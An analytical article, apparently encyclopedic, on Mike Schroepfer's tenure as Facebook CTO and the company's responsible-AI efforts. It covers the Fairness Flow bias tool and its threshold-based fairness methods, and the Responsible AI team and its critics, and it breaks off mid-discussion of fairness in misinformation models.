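# Mike Schroepfer and Facebook's responsible-AI commitments: Fairness Flow, the Responsible AI team and the Partnership on AI

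## Schroepfer's role and public account of responsible AI

Mike Schroepfer is an engineer and climate investor who was chief technology officer (CTO) of Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) from March 2013 to March 2022. In those years the company answered doubts about the ethics of its artificial intelligence by pointing to Fairness Flow, an internal tool for measuring bias; a central Responsible AI team; and its founding membership in the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies set up in 2016 to develop good practice in the field. Schroepfer was the executive in charge of the technology, but much of this defense came from colleagues or from company posts without a byline. His own statements were mostly about a related problem, removing harmful posts from the platform.

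### The AI groups under the CTO

Schroepfer studied computer science at Stanford, ran engineering at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and joined Facebook in 2008 to head its engineering. According to a May 2019 New York Times profile, reprinted in the NZ Herald, he and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, recruited AI researchers from 2013 in the hope of rivaling Google. Yann LeCun of New York University founded the research lab, Facebook AI Research (FAIR). Schroepfer also built an Applied Machine Learning team (AML) to turn the lab's work into products such as face recognition and translation.

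After the Paris terrorist attacks of late 2015, the applied team built a system that flagged posts about the Islamic State or al-Qaida that probably broke Facebook's rules and sent them to human reviewers. By mid-2017 the team was spending more effort on detecting harmful content, which Facebook called "integrity" work, than on anything else.

Both groups reported directly to Schroepfer until January 2018, when LeCun told Quartz that the CTO "no longer has the bandwidth" to oversee them. Facebook hired Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM executive, to run both. LeCun and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of AML, now reported to Pesenti, who reported to Schroepfer. In City A.M.'s *Facebook hires Jerome Pesenti, an expert from UK startup BenevolentAI*, Schroepfer said Pesenti would "co-ordinate and drive our AI strategy across the entire company". When AI ethics became a public matter for Facebook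 a few months later, Schroepfer was still responsible for the work but no longer managed the groups directly.

### How a model learns, and how it goes wrong

Most of the systems at issue are classifiers, programs that sort things into categories. Schroepfer explained the usual way of making one in a 2020 interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Facebook’s CTO Is at War With Bad Content*. People label a large number of photos "cat" or "dog". Engineers train a neural network on the labeled photos, and with enough examples it learns to tell the animals apart. For content moderation, the examples are posts, and the labels are reviewers' judgments on whether each post breaks a rule.

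A trained classifier typically gives each new post a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which the system acts. In an example that VentureBeat attributed to Candela, the threshold is 40%, and the software flags every post that scores higher. Some flagged posts will be harmless, and these are called false positives. Harmful posts that score below the threshold are false negatives.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose that 100 posts in a batch of 1,000 are hateful. A low threshold might flag 150 posts, 90 of them hateful, which leaves 60 false positives and 10 false negatives. A higher one might flag 70 posts, 65 of them hateful, which leaves 5 false positives and 35 false negatives. The right setting depends on how much wrongful removal the company will accept to spare people abuse.

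Algorithmic bias concerns how a system's errors are distributed across groups. Quartz, writing in the week of Facebook's 2018 developer conference, described a biased algorithm as one that systematically gives certain groups worse results along lines of race, gender or age. If most of those 60 false positives were posts in one dialect, its speakers would lose legitimate posts far more often than other users, and the overall error rate would not show this. The disparity may arise because reviewers mislabel posts in that dialect or because the training data contain too few of them.

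### The case Facebook made in May 2018

In March 2018 The New York Times and other news outlets revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had used data taken from millions of Facebook users without their consent to profile voters for Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Zuckerberg testified before Congress for two days in April and, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook’s Problems?* (2018), repeatedly reassured lawmakers that AI would soon fix many of the platform's problems. In London, a parliamentary committee questioned Schroepfer about the scandal for more than four hours, and the Labour politician Ian Lucas told him, "I remain unconvinced that your company has integrity."

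F8, Facebook's annual conference for software developers, followed within weeks. Facebook usually devoted the second day to futuristic projects, such as typing with the brain the year before. This time the program included a talk on AI ethics, which would have been a minor item in any other year, according to The Ringer (2018).

Facebook argued that day that people cannot read everything its two billion users post, so software has to do much of the checking. Guy Rosen, a vice president of product management, made the case most fully in a signed post, *Using Technology to Remove the Bad Stuff Before It's Even Reported* (2018). He wrote that a company that finds bad content itself need not wait for someone to report it, and that the time saved can save a life when a user has expressed thoughts of suicide. On stage, Schroepfer said Facebook's tools had removed almost two million pieces of terrorist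 propaganda, 99 percent of them before anyone reported them. "Compared to a few years ago, this is great progress," he said, according to Engadget's *Facebook* (2018). "But it's clear we still have a lot of work to do."

CNN (2018) described the 99 percent as the share detected before humans had seen the material. This is a stronger claim than Engadget's, since thousands of people can see a post without reporting it. On either reading, the figure is a share of the propaganda that Facebook found, so it does not measure how much Facebook missed.

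The other half of the argument concerned the risks of AI itself, and here the speaker was Isabel Kloumann, a Facebook data scientist. "We have to decide: 'How should this AI treat people?'" she told the audience. She also said that "process checks alone are not enough" and that the company had guidelines for detecting and correcting bias in its algorithms. The fullest statement is in the company's written summary of the day, Facebook's *AI at F8 2018* (2018). It sets out safeguards for successive stages of a product's life:

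- Before development, a diverse workforce "might prevent some problems" by bringing more points of view to the planning.
- During development, research and privacy reviews could catch others.
- After launch, staff can search for bias with internal tools such as Fairness Flow.

The summary has no byline on Facebook's engineering site, though SlashGear's *F8 2018 day 2 puts new Facebook AI in the spotlight* (2018) quoted a sentence from it as Pesenti's writing. Nobody credited it to Schroepfer, and none of his remarks quoted in the reports by Engadget, CNN and The Ringer is about bias.

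The argument is sensible but rather thin. It is worded in terms of "might", "could" and "can", and the summary has no detail on who would decide whether a measured gap was acceptable, or whether a bad result could delay a launch. The two halves of the day were also in tension, because a classifier's bias will spread further when fewer people check its decisions. Schroepfer wanted AI that could work at large scale with little or no human supervision, while Kloumann's concern, as Engadget reported it, was how a machine could tell an unpopular opinion from one meant to spread hate.

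### F8 2019 and the Portal camera

Schroepfer's tone was more chastened a year later, when he opened the second day of F8 2019 by listing election interference, misinformation and hate speech as problems the company would have to work on "day after day, month after month, year after year". He said "really hard lessons" had made Facebook's engineers realize they were responsible for understanding "the bad, the unintended consequences" of a technology as well as the good. He ended his introduction by saying that if Facebook did this work well, "we earn the right to build that future". The newsletter char.gd's *Facebook makes the case that AI can work* (2019) called this the most self-aware remark of the event, but objected to the assumption that Facebook would be the one to build that future.

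The figures were large. By Schroepfer's count, which VentureBeat reported, Facebook removed more than 700 million fake accounts in a single quarter, along with tens of millions of posts that showed nudity or violence. The rates at which software acted before users did were uneven, as Engadget's *Facebook has a three-part plan for making AI more 'inclusive'* (2019) reported:

| Category | Proactive rate, F8 2019 |
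|---|---|
| Spam, fake accounts, terrorist propaganda | more than 99% |
| Hate speech | 51.6% |
| Harassment | 14.9% |

Schroepfer later explained the spread to IEEE Spectrum. He said a classifier can recognize a naked body without knowing any language or culture, but hate speech depends on context, sometimes including recent news. For example, wishing that someone were in a mosque meant little before the Christchurch shootings of March 2019 but could be a terrible thing to say afterwards.

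Schroepfer's colleagues again addressed fairness. According to Facebook (2019), Candela, who also led the Responsible AI team, argued that fairness questions arise at every step, from the labels to the action taken on a prediction, and that teams should document how they settle them. Lade Obamehinti, who led technical strategy for the company's augmented- and virtual-reality software team, gave the most concrete example. She had been testing a pre-production Portal, a video-calling device whose camera uses AI to follow the person speaking. While she was telling an animated story about food, she said, the camera "zoomed in on my white, male colleague instead of me."

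Obamehinti, who is Nigerian-American, investigated the fault and found gaps in representation behind the camera's AI. Engadget wrote that these gaps could have led to the failure. Mic's *AI can be racist and discriminatory* (2019) described how she broadened the data sets to include more genders, ages and skin tones. Facebook also began testing skin tones under different lighting. She then wrote a general procedure for user studies, algorithm development and system validation. Under this "inclusive AI" process, described in Facebook's *Day 2 of F8 2019* (2019), teams check vision systems across skin tone, age and gender presentation, and voice systems across dialect, age and gender. For example, engineers working on augmented-reality effects trained hand recognition on a range of skin tones. The company said that many product teams were already using the process.

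The episode is decent evidence for Facebook's 2018 argument about hiring, since a tester whom the camera followed correctly might never have noticed anything wrong. But it also shows how much had depended on who happened to test the camera, and a routine test is the obvious remedy. How well the remedy worked is harder to judge, because neither the company's summaries of the day nor the press reports gave error rates by skin tone, before or after. Two years later, Facebook's *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone* (2021) described the Portal work in a single sentence, as an effort to make sure the camera "performed well for diverse populations", and did not mention the prototype.

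Caroline Sinders, a machine-learning designer, raised a further limit in Mic. A system can do harm through surveillance of particular populations as well as through unequal accuracy, and recognizing everyone equally well does not stop it from being used for surveillance. Designers therefore have to ask what they want the system to do in the first place. Facebook's inclusive AI process, as the company described it, dealt with performance.

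### "It's never going to go to zero"

In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook, whose software did not flag the video. The Counter Extremism Project pointed out in *Facebook’s Much-Touted Improvements to Remove Extremist Content Fail* that the day before the attack, Fortune had published a profile in which Schroepfer promoted the company's AI by demonstrating software that could tell marijuana from broccoli with about 90 percent accuracy. That one test does not measure the accuracy of the whole system, but a 10 percent error rate, if it held across billions of posts a day, would mean hundreds of millions of daily mistakes.

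In the week of F8, Schroepfer told CNN Business that Facebook was "not where we'd like to be" and that he understood the criticism. The interview also ran as SouthGATV's *Facebook is doubling down on AI to clean up the social network*. The New York Times profile by Cade Metz and Mike Isaac appeared later that month and drew on three interviews. In two of them, Schroepfer began by saying hopefully that AI could be the solution, then became emotional. He teared up when the reporters raised Christchurch.

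Schroepfer attributed the miss to the training data. Facebook had built its detectors for graphic violence from existing images, such as people kicking cats, dogs attacking people and cars hitting pedestrians. He said "none of those look a lot like this video", which the gunman filmed from a first-person viewpoint, as in a computer game. A classifier trained on past examples is weakest on events unlike any it has seen, so people trying to evade it have good reason to produce such material.

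Schroepfer conceded in the interview that harmful posts were "never going to go to zero." He did expect an "endgame", but not one in which "everything's solved" and the engineers have no more work to do. This was more modest than Zuckerberg's forecast to Congress a year earlier that AI tools could detect and remove hate speech within five to ten years. The two forecasts are compatible, since a tool can work and still miss some posts, but they set very different expectations.

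According to the profile, Facebook's software also automatically caught 51 percent of the hate speech on the site, a figure that Facebook later raised to 65 percent. The figure was probably a share of only the hate speech that Facebook removed. When Schroepfer gave IEEE Spectrum the number for early 2020, 88.8 percent, he described it as a share of "the hate-speech content we removed". If Facebook removed 100 hateful posts and left 900 up, the rate would still be 89 percent as long as its software had found 89 of the 100 first.

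In September 2019, Schroepfer told Vanian (2019), in *Facebook's CTO*, that he greeted new engineers by showing them headlines attacking the company and telling them "the criticism is warranted". He said that optimists who build technology find it hard to assume bad intent, but "that's exactly what you have to do". In 2020, when about 35,000 people worked on moderation and safety, he told IEEE Spectrum that he did not expect a fully automated system anytime soon. These remarks are candid about abuse by users, but they hardly address whether Facebook's own models treated some groups worse than others.

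Schroepfer appears to have made no public statement on responsible AI since stepping down as CTO. His later interviews, including Unsupervised Learning's *Former CTO of Meta Mike Schroepfer* and CTVC's *Mike Schroepfer on atoms, not bits* (2026), are mainly about energy, climate investment and building data centers.

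## Fairness Flow: how Facebook measured bias in its models

Fairness Flow is the easiest of Facebook's three commitments to examine, because it was working software and the company eventually published a fair amount about its statistical methods, though much less about the results it produced.

### The jobs test

Isabel Kloumann presented Fairness Flow at F8 on May 2, 2018. Facebook had first tried it on an algorithm that recommended jobs. According to Quartz, the test covered the diversity of the training data and the quality of the recommendations for men and women, and for people over and under 40. Facebook did not say why it started with that algorithm, whether the test had found any bias, or whether engineers had changed the algorithm afterwards.

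It is unclear which algorithm this was. The Ringer reported that it served Facebook's internal job board, while a company spokesperson told Quartz that it matched job seekers with companies looking to hire. A fault in a public service would have affected far more people than one in an internal job board.

Kloumann told the audience that "any engineer can plug in to this technology" through Facebook's internal machine-learning platform, and that the company was working to extend it to every product. Facebook also said it had developed the tool with outside organizations, including Stanford and the Brookings Institution. But a Brookings spokesperson told Quartz that the institution had not worked on the tool and had invited Facebook to roundtables for a paper on algorithmic bias. Facebook's spokesperson confirmed that ideas from the roundtables had informed the design.

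### What the tool measures

The fullest public description came almost three years later, in Facebook's *How we’re using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better for everyone* (2021). Kloumann and Jonathan Tannen, an engineering manager, signed the post, which appeared three weeks after a critical investigation of the Responsible AI team.

The core of Fairness Flow is a library of code in the Python programming language. To test a model, an engineer supplies a data set with four kinds of information:

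- the model's predictions;
- the labels, which serve as the correct answers;
- the group each case belongs to, such as a gender or an age band;
- sampling weights, which correct for a test set that contains too many or too few cases of some kind.

The engineer also specifies the type of model and the metrics to calculate. The software splits the data by group, counts the examples in each, checks how accurately the model classifies or ranks each group's content, and looks for systematic over- or underprediction. The engineer can get a full report, with measures of statistical confidence and a guide to interpreting the results, or send the numbers to a database for regular monitoring.

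A gap between groups is a reason to investigate but does not by itself show that the model is unfair. The model may have seen too few examples from one group, or its data may not capture how people in that group behave.

All of this assumes that the labels are right, so Facebook distinguished model bias from label bias. A model is biased if it systematically over- or underestimates an outcome for some group, or applies different standards to different groups. For example, a biased spam filter might flag one group's posts but not similar posts from another group. Label bias means that the human reviewers treated groups inconsistently in these ways before the model was trained.

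### The 1/(1+c) rule

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) sets out the reasoning behind Facebook's approach. Its 16 authors, including Kloumann, Tannen and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, all worked at Facebook. The paper starts with a doctor who must decide whether to give chemotherapy to patients who may have cancer.

Let *p* be the probability that a patient has cancer. If the doctor treats the patient, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that the treatment is unnecessary, which is a false positive. Count the harm of that as 1. If the doctor does not treat, there is a probability *p* that a cancer goes untreated, a false negative, and the harm of that is *c*. Treating has the lower expected cost when

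1 − *p* < *c* × *p*, or equivalently *p* > 1/(1 + *c*).

If the doctor judges an untreated cancer to be four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy, *c* is 4 and the threshold is 1/5. The doctor should treat everyone whose risk is above 20%.

Bakalar and colleagues apply this to hypothetical groups of female and male patients. The cancer is more common among the women (26%) than the men (22%), and a larger share of the men are in the lower-risk categories.

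| Risk of cancer | Women (of whom have cancer) | Men (of whom have cancer) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | Don't treat |
| 16% | 6 (1) | 12 (2) | Don't treat |
| 25% | 8 (2) | 4 (1) | Treat |
| 50% | 10 (5) | 6 (3) | Treat |

The 20% threshold is right for both sexes because the formula depends only on the cost ratio, not on how common the cancer is in each group. But the results look unequal, because the doctor misses two of the nine cancers in women (a false-negative rate of 22%) and three of the seven in men (43%).

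Many researchers would regard that gap as unfair and try to close it. The table shows that two ways of doing so would each leave one sex worse off without benefiting the other. Treating the 12 men in the 16% category as well would catch two more cancers and cut the men's rate to 14%, but ten men would have chemotherapy for nothing. By the doctor's own weights, that is ten units of harm to avoid eight. Withholding treatment from the eight women in the 25% category would raise the women's rate to 44%, about level with the men's. It would spare six women unnecessary chemotherapy but leave two more cancers untreated, which is eight units of harm to avoid six.

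So Bakalar and colleagues compare implied thresholds instead. An implied threshold is the real probability of the outcome among the cases that a system only just decides to act on. It should be the same for every group unless mistakes are more harmful for some groups than for others. For example, a cancer that was more aggressive in women would justify treating women at a lower risk than men, even though this would widen the gap in false-negative rates.

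The formula can also be used in reverse to find the cost ratio a threshold implies, which is useful when a system's designers never chose one. A hospital that treated women at a risk of 25% or more, but men at 16% or more, would be acting as if a missed cancer were three times as bad as needless treatment for women and five times as bad for men. If nobody intended that difference, it is a mistake.

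### From patients to posts

In the cancer example both kinds of error harm the patient, but on a social network they harm different people. A spam filter that is too strict hurts the people whose posts it wrongly removes, while one that is too lenient hurts everyone who has to read the spam. If a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a piece of missed spam, *c* is 0.1 and the filter should remove a post only when it is at least 91% sure the post is spam.

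Bakalar and colleagues have further objections to equal error rates here, which they illustrate with a system for removing bullying. If one group posts more bullying than another, equalizing the error rates would usually mean being more lenient with that group, as if bullying mattered less when its members did it.

Error rates also depend on how many clearly harmless posts a group writes. If the system wrongly removes ten posts from each of two groups, and one group wrote 1,000 harmless posts and the other 2,000, the false-positive rates are 1% and 0.5%. The difference may only mean that the second group writes more posts like birthday greetings. Bullies could exploit false-negative rates in a similar way by flooding the site with abuse that the software easily catches. This would lower their group's false-negative rate, and a system built to keep the rates equal would have to be more lenient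 with the rest of their posts.

A model's score is often not a true probability, so the analysts estimate the implied threshold from outcomes. A score of 0.8 might mean a 60% chance of a violation in one group's posts and a 40% chance in another's. If 0.8 is the cutoff, the system removes the second group's posts on weaker evidence. Few posts score exactly 0.8, so the analysts fit a line through the outcomes of posts with scores on either side, giving the most weight to those nearest the cutoff. The line's height at the cutoff is their estimate, which they call the "prevalence at the threshold".

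I find the case against equal error rates as a default persuasive on incentives and on easy posts, but equal thresholds also have a weakness. A model may be much worse at telling harmful posts from harmless ones in a language that was rare in its training data, and still have the same implied threshold there as everywhere else. Speakers of that language would face more wrongful removals, more unpunished abuse or both. An engineer would have to notice this from the report's other measures, such as accuracy and the number of examples per group.

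### Difficult posts and strict labelers

To look for label bias, Facebook compared ordinary labelers' decisions with experts' decisions on the same posts. Simple error rates are misleading here too, because labelers may make more mistakes on one group's posts only because those posts are harder to judge. Facebook separated bias from difficulty using signal detection theory, a model of decision-making from the 1940s and '50s also used to study radar operators and medical diagnosis.

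In the theory, a labeler weighs the evidence that a post breaks a rule and reports the post if the evidence passes a personal threshold. The strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for harmless posts and another, centered higher, for violating posts. The distance between the centers is the separation, written *d′*. A large separation means the two kinds of post are easy to tell apart.

Both quantities can be calculated from the labelers' error rates. If Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the labeler's threshold is *t* = Φ⁻¹(1 − false-positive rate), and the separation is *d′* = *t* − Φ⁻¹(false-negative rate). Given the share of posts that actually break the rule, Bayes' theorem converts *t* and *d′* into an implied threshold, just as for a model.

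Suppose, for example, that 10% of the posts in each of three dialects break a rule:

| Dialect | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Separation | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 2.1 | 15% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 2.1 | 7% |
| C | 15% | 35% | 1.4 | 15% |

Labelers make more errors of both kinds on dialect C than on dialect A, but they apply the same standard to both, and the posts in C are harder to judge. Posts in dialect B are as easy to judge as those in A, but labelers act on much weaker evidence when judging them, which Facebook would normally read as bias.

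The distinction is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that prejudice can itself lower separation, if labelers care less about labeling one group's posts correctly and rush them. The model also gives wrong answers when posts fall into three clusters, such as clear violations, clearly harmless posts and a large ambiguous set in between.

### Who chooses the definition

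This arithmetic doesn't determine the value of *c* or whether it should be the same for every group. Bakalar and colleagues assign those decisions to the people responsible for a product's goals and rules, with advice from experts and from people who might be harmed. For example, a platform might decide that wrongly removing a woman's post is worse than wrongly removing a man's. The analysts would then check that the system applied the two resulting thresholds. Facebook (2021) wrote in a summary of the paper that fairness also depends on whether the rules themselves are "fair, just, and reasonable".

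It is sensible to keep engineers from settling such questions by accident when they pick a formula. But a team that never discusses them gets equal thresholds by default, and that default already reflects a judgment that reducing the total harm from errors matters more than how evenly the errors fall.

Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, reported that Fairness Flow's guidelines listed four definitions of fairness and described two of them, using speech recognition as the example. A system might have to understand every accent equally well, or only reach a minimum accuracy for each. Software that is 98% accurate for one accent and 91% for another fails the first test but passes the second if the minimum is 90%. Hao added that the guidelines on which definition to use were not binding, which became important in a dispute over models that detect misinformation.

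Candela described a similar set of definitions in the Weights & Biases interview *Joaquin Candela — Definitions of Fairness*. He named a minimum quality of service, equal treatment, and equity, which can mean extra protection for a group with a history of disadvantage. He said an engineer like him should be asking such questions "but not answering" them.

His main example was India's 2019 general election. Facebook did not have enough reviewers to check every post for interference, so a model picked out civic or political posts for them to review first. If it underestimated such posts in one language, that language would get too few reviewers. Candela's team chose equal treatment, which meant that a score of 0.6 should indicate a roughly 60% chance that a post was civic or political, whatever its language. The team had no data on caste or religion and used language and region as stand-ins.

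### Optional, partial and diagnostic

The Indian election model is also one of two examples in the civil rights audit that Facebook published in July 2020. The other is the Portal camera, for which Facebook said it had used the accompanying guidelines to build test data. The audit's chapter on algorithms contains no accuracy figures for either.

The auditors' description of the tool is hard to reconcile with what Kloumann had said on stage two years earlier. They wrote that Facebook had "just begun to pilot" Fairness Flow and its guidelines, that teams had applied them only a limited number of times, and that some teams could not use them at all. The tool covered one common type of algorithm. The auditors had not had full access to the details and could not say whether it worked. They wanted Facebook to make fairness checks mandatory across the company and to test existing models regularly.

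By March 2021 Facebook had opened the tool to product teams throughout the company, but it admitted three remaining limits in the post. Teams did not have to use Fairness Flow, although Facebook encouraged it and aimed to require "comprehensive fairness assessments over time". The tool could not analyze every type of model. And as a diagnostic tool, it could not fix the problems it found.

Instagram had gone furthest in adopting Fairness Flow. Its documentation for models that detect harmful content already included a bias assessment made with the tool, and its Equity team hoped to cover all the app's models by the end of 2022. Facebook was also starting to use the tool on its advertising system. But the post does not report how many models engineers had tested, what share had failed or what happened next. These omissions matter because, according to Hao, Facebook had thousands of models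 running in 2018 and had measured almost none of them for bias.

Even if Facebook had made Fairness Flow mandatory, the software would still have needed data on who belonged to which group. Bakalar and colleagues wrote that internet platforms rarely collect or infer race, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, and that they had sometimes lacked the data to study certain groups. Hao, however, reported that the traits attached to users' profiles included race, and that software estimated some of these traits. A company can test for racial bias only if it handles racial data, which creates other risks.

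### The critics' objections

Fairness Flow was, as The Next Web complained, an opt-in "observe and report" tool that fixed nothing. Bakalar and colleagues left out automatic repairs because, they argued, forcing a model to meet a fairness metric makes it less accurate and can hide the cause of the bias, such as missing data or a badly chosen target. They wanted engineers to find and correct the cause instead. This is a good argument for a tool that only diagnoses, though it depends on somebody being obliged to act on the diagnosis.

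Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told VentureBeat that Fairness Flow only confirmed that the "garbage" coming out of a model matched what engineers had fed into it. He said Facebook's standard would seem to allow a system that shows advertisements for technology jobs mainly to men if mostly men click on them.

The comparison with experts partly answers Cook for labels that people assign, but there is no such answer for clicks. Bakalar and colleagues themselves use clicks as an example of something a website can measure perfectly, so a model that predicted them equally well for both sexes would pass. Whether clicks are the right thing to predict is a separate question, and a footnote excludes the choice of label from their definition of label bias. They knew how much that choice can matter, since they cite a healthcare algorithm that used patients' costs as a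 proxy for their medical needs and so disadvantaged African Americans, who tended to incur lower costs than equally sick white patients. They also list a badly chosen target among the causes engineers should look for once measurements show that a model is unfair. But if a model predicted clicks equally well for both sexes, the measurements would show no unfairness and engineers would have no prompt to look. Cook went too far in suggesting that Facebook might be "fine with bias" if it was systemic enough, but he was right about what the software could detect.

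Os Keyes, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, called Fairness Flow "a very standard process". Bakalar and colleagues made a similar point, writing that none of their solutions was entirely novel on its own. Keyes also doubted that the tool could handle people who belong to several groups at once. Bakalar and colleagues list intersections of groups among the possible comparisons, so the method can handle such people, although each intersection leaves fewer cases to measure.

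Keyes's criticism of how Facebook established the truth was stronger. Facebook compared labelers with a single set of expert answers, and Keyes asked where the experts came from and whether accuracy meant the same thing to labelers in Dubai, Germany and Kosovo. In its post, Facebook said only that the experts were subject-matter experts at the company or experienced labelers, and conceded that their labels could also be biased. In the paper, the expert's job is to apply the written policy correctly, so the test can show that a labeler in Dubai departs from the policy, but not whether the policy suits Dubai. Keyes's last complaint, that "we don't even make everyone do the thing", repeated what Facebook had already admitted.

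An earlier critique from the AI Now Institute at New York University, *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018), lists Fairness Flow with toolkits from IBM, Google and Microsoft and criticises the whole category. It warned that technical fixes let companies say they have solved a problem, draw attention away from continuing harm and spare companies costlier kinds of review. The report had not examined Facebook's tool in particular, and its warning was a prediction about how companies would use such tools. The 2021 paper is more modest than the report feared, since it calls it irresponsible to claim that tools alone can remove the risk of unfairness. Facebook's publicity fits the prediction better, because the company announced the jobs test as evidence of its care over bias but did not publish the result.

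### After 2021

It is unclear how widely Meta continued to use Fairness Flow. Its best-known later work on fairness was in advertising and involved a different tool, the Variance Reduction System, which followed a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing ads. The system changes how Meta delivers all ads that advertisers identify as being for housing, employment or credit. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, judged that it still fell short of the minimum for nondiscriminatory delivery.

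In 2020, the civil rights auditors told Facebook that it could not wait for experts to agree on what fairness requires. Meta said the same in *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), writing "we know we cannot wait for consensus".

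## The Responsible AI team: its mandate, its critics and its end

Product teams could ignore Fairness Flow, so its value depended on whether anyone at Facebook had the authority to make them use it. The Responsible AI team, which developed the tool and wrote its guidelines, was the obvious candidate, but it still lacked that authority in 2021. Its critics also thought it was working on the wrong problem.

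### From five people to a company priority

In March 2018, days after the Cambridge Analytica revelations, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela began a conference talk on AI and ethics by saying he had just had "the hardest five days in my tenure at Facebook". Soon after, Schroepfer asked him to start a team that would examine how the company's algorithms affected society. Hao, whose 2021 investigation for MIT Technology Review is the main source on the team, called the directive "a little vague".

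The team started work in April as the Society and AI Lab (SAIL), with five people from different parts of the company. Candela was now supposed to make Facebook's AI models less harmful. He knew the systems well because he had built many of them. His earlier team's software let engineers with little AI experience train a model within days, and by mid-2016 they had used it to train more than a million models.

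The lab's early ideas went well beyond bias. One proposal was to detect comments that expressed extreme views and hide them unless a reader chose to see them. Members also hoped the lab would eventually evaluate AI projects across Facebook and stop those that broke its guidelines. But former employees told Hao that it was hard to get funding or support for work that did not help the company grow, and many of the ideas remained theoretical.

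On September 20, 2018, Zuckerberg met Candela for the first time since the lab's creation and asked what he had learned about bias, particularly in content moderation. Bias then became Candela's top priority, and he got more money and a bigger team. Three weeks before the meeting, Donald Trump had tweeted #StopTheBias in support of the claim that technology companies suppressed conservatives. Hao presented the meeting as a response to that pressure, but in an interview with Hickey, *Karen Hao on Facebook's AI crisis*, she said she was not sure the two men had explicitly discussed the #StopTheBias campaign. In 2020 the lab merged with a data privacy team, and the combined group took the name Responsible AI.

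Hao asked Schroepfer why he had created a central team instead of telling existing teams to do the work. He said this was "best practice" at Facebook for an area that was important, urgent and "not well-defined". He said product teams would take on more of the work as the area matured, but the company would still need the central team to keep up with the latest research. Hao also reported, without quoting him, that he predicted Congress would soon pass laws on algorithmic discrimination, which gave Facebook another reason to make progress. A spokesperson denied that the company had acted to protect growth or to prepare for regulation, and said it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do".

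Schroepfer's reasoning is sound for a new field, but a central team without power over the product teams has to rely on persuasion. Facebook (2021) reported in June of that year that the product teams within its AI organization were beginning to include fairness in their goals, and that it aimed to require similar goals across the rest of the company "eventually". The Responsible AI team had also begun work on an impact assessment to complement Facebook's existing launch reviews. The post does not mention any power to stop a launch, which the lab had originally hoped for.

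### The wrong problem

Hao's argument begins with Facebook's ranking models, which predicted which posts a user would like, share or comment on and moved those posts up the news feed. Krishna Gade, an engineering manager for the news feed from 2016 to 2018, told Hao that teams tested each new model on a small share of users to see how it affected engagement. They discarded a model that reduced engagement too much. A model that spread fewer falsehoods but also led to many fewer comments would probably have failed this test.

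Inflammatory posts tend to be engaging. In a 2016 internal presentation, a Facebook researcher attributed 64% of all joins to extremist groups to the company's recommendation tools. Zuckerberg conceded the general point in November 2018 with a simplified chart showing engagement rising as posts came closer to breaking the rules. He proposed training software to recognize "borderline" posts and show them to fewer people.

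Hao doubted that this would work, because classifiers are slow to recognize new kinds of falsehood and the ranking models keep promoting whatever the classifiers miss.

The Responsible AI team had no mandate over those ranking models. Candela told Hao that other teams were responsible for them and that it was "not feasible" for his team to study everything. Hao then obtained a list of Facebook's other initiatives on misinformation, hate speech and polarization, and reported that none of the teams behind them had a mandate to change the recommendation systems to limit misinformation either.

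She concluded that Facebook concentrated on bias because measuring it helped the company respond to Republican complaints and the threat of regulation, whereas changing the ranking models would have reduced engagement and therefore growth.

The early steps of the argument are well supported by internal documents, a former manager who spoke under his own name and Zuckerberg's own chart. Hao's finding about the team's mandate is also strong, because Candela accepted that the work lay outside it. However, Facebook did take some action on ranking. Zuckerberg's plan for borderline posts changed what the feed promoted, by adding a correction to models that were still optimized for engagement.

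Other parts of Hao's account rely on unnamed former employees, many of whom had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared retaliation. One, an AI researcher who joined in 2018, said his team had confirmed in "study after study" that models that maximize engagement increase polarization. He also said his team had proposed showing less depressing material to users who might be depressed, and that leaders hesitated over anything that reduced engagement. A Facebook spokesperson could not find documentation for the proposal.

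The company's motive is the least certain part of Hao's account. Facebook did not let her interview Zuckerberg, and she qualified her explanation to Hickey with "I think".

Three outside experts supported her criticism. Rumman Chowdhury, whose startup advised companies on responsible AI, read the team's documentation and found its work "so oddly removed from Facebook as a product". Ellery Roberts Biddle of Ranking Digital Rights, a nonprofit that studies technology companies' effects on human rights, asked whether recommending extremist groups would count as fair if everyone got the recommendation. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who worked with Facebook on detecting false images and video, said the company did "just enough to be able to put the press release out".

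Biddle's question exposes a limit of the team's approach. Comparing groups can show that a system treats them differently, but not that it harms all of them.

Facebook replied that the teams responsible for each part of the platform handled the effect of ranking on misinformation. A spokesperson told Hao that giving such work to a single team was "not how the company operates". Hao pointed out that Schroepfer had told her the opposite. He had described setting up dedicated teams for important, ill-defined problems as the company's normal practice. The two could both have been right about who did what, because they were talking about different work, but their accounts of how the company generally operated conflicted. Neither explained why misinformation did not qualify for a dedicated team under Schroepfer's test.

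### Two meanings of a fair misinformation model

Facebook staff disagreed about what fairness meant for models that detect misinformation. In a case study in Fairness Flow's documentation, the Responsible AI team wrote that if conservatives posted a larger share of misinformation, "as judged by public consensus", a fair model should flag a larger share of conservative posts, and that the same rule applied to liberals. Members of the policy team under Joel Kaplan, the vice president of global public policy and Facebook's highest-ranking Republican, took fairness to mean that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals.

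Suppose that conservatives and liberals each post 1,000 times about health, and that 100 of the conservative posts and 50 of the liberal ones are false. A model that catches 80% of the false posts on each side, and flags no accurate ones, will flag 80 conservative posts and 40 liberal ones. The Responsible AI team would call this fair. To satisfy the policy staff, engineers would have to let another 40 false conservative posts through, or flag 40 more liberal posts, at least 30 of them accurate.

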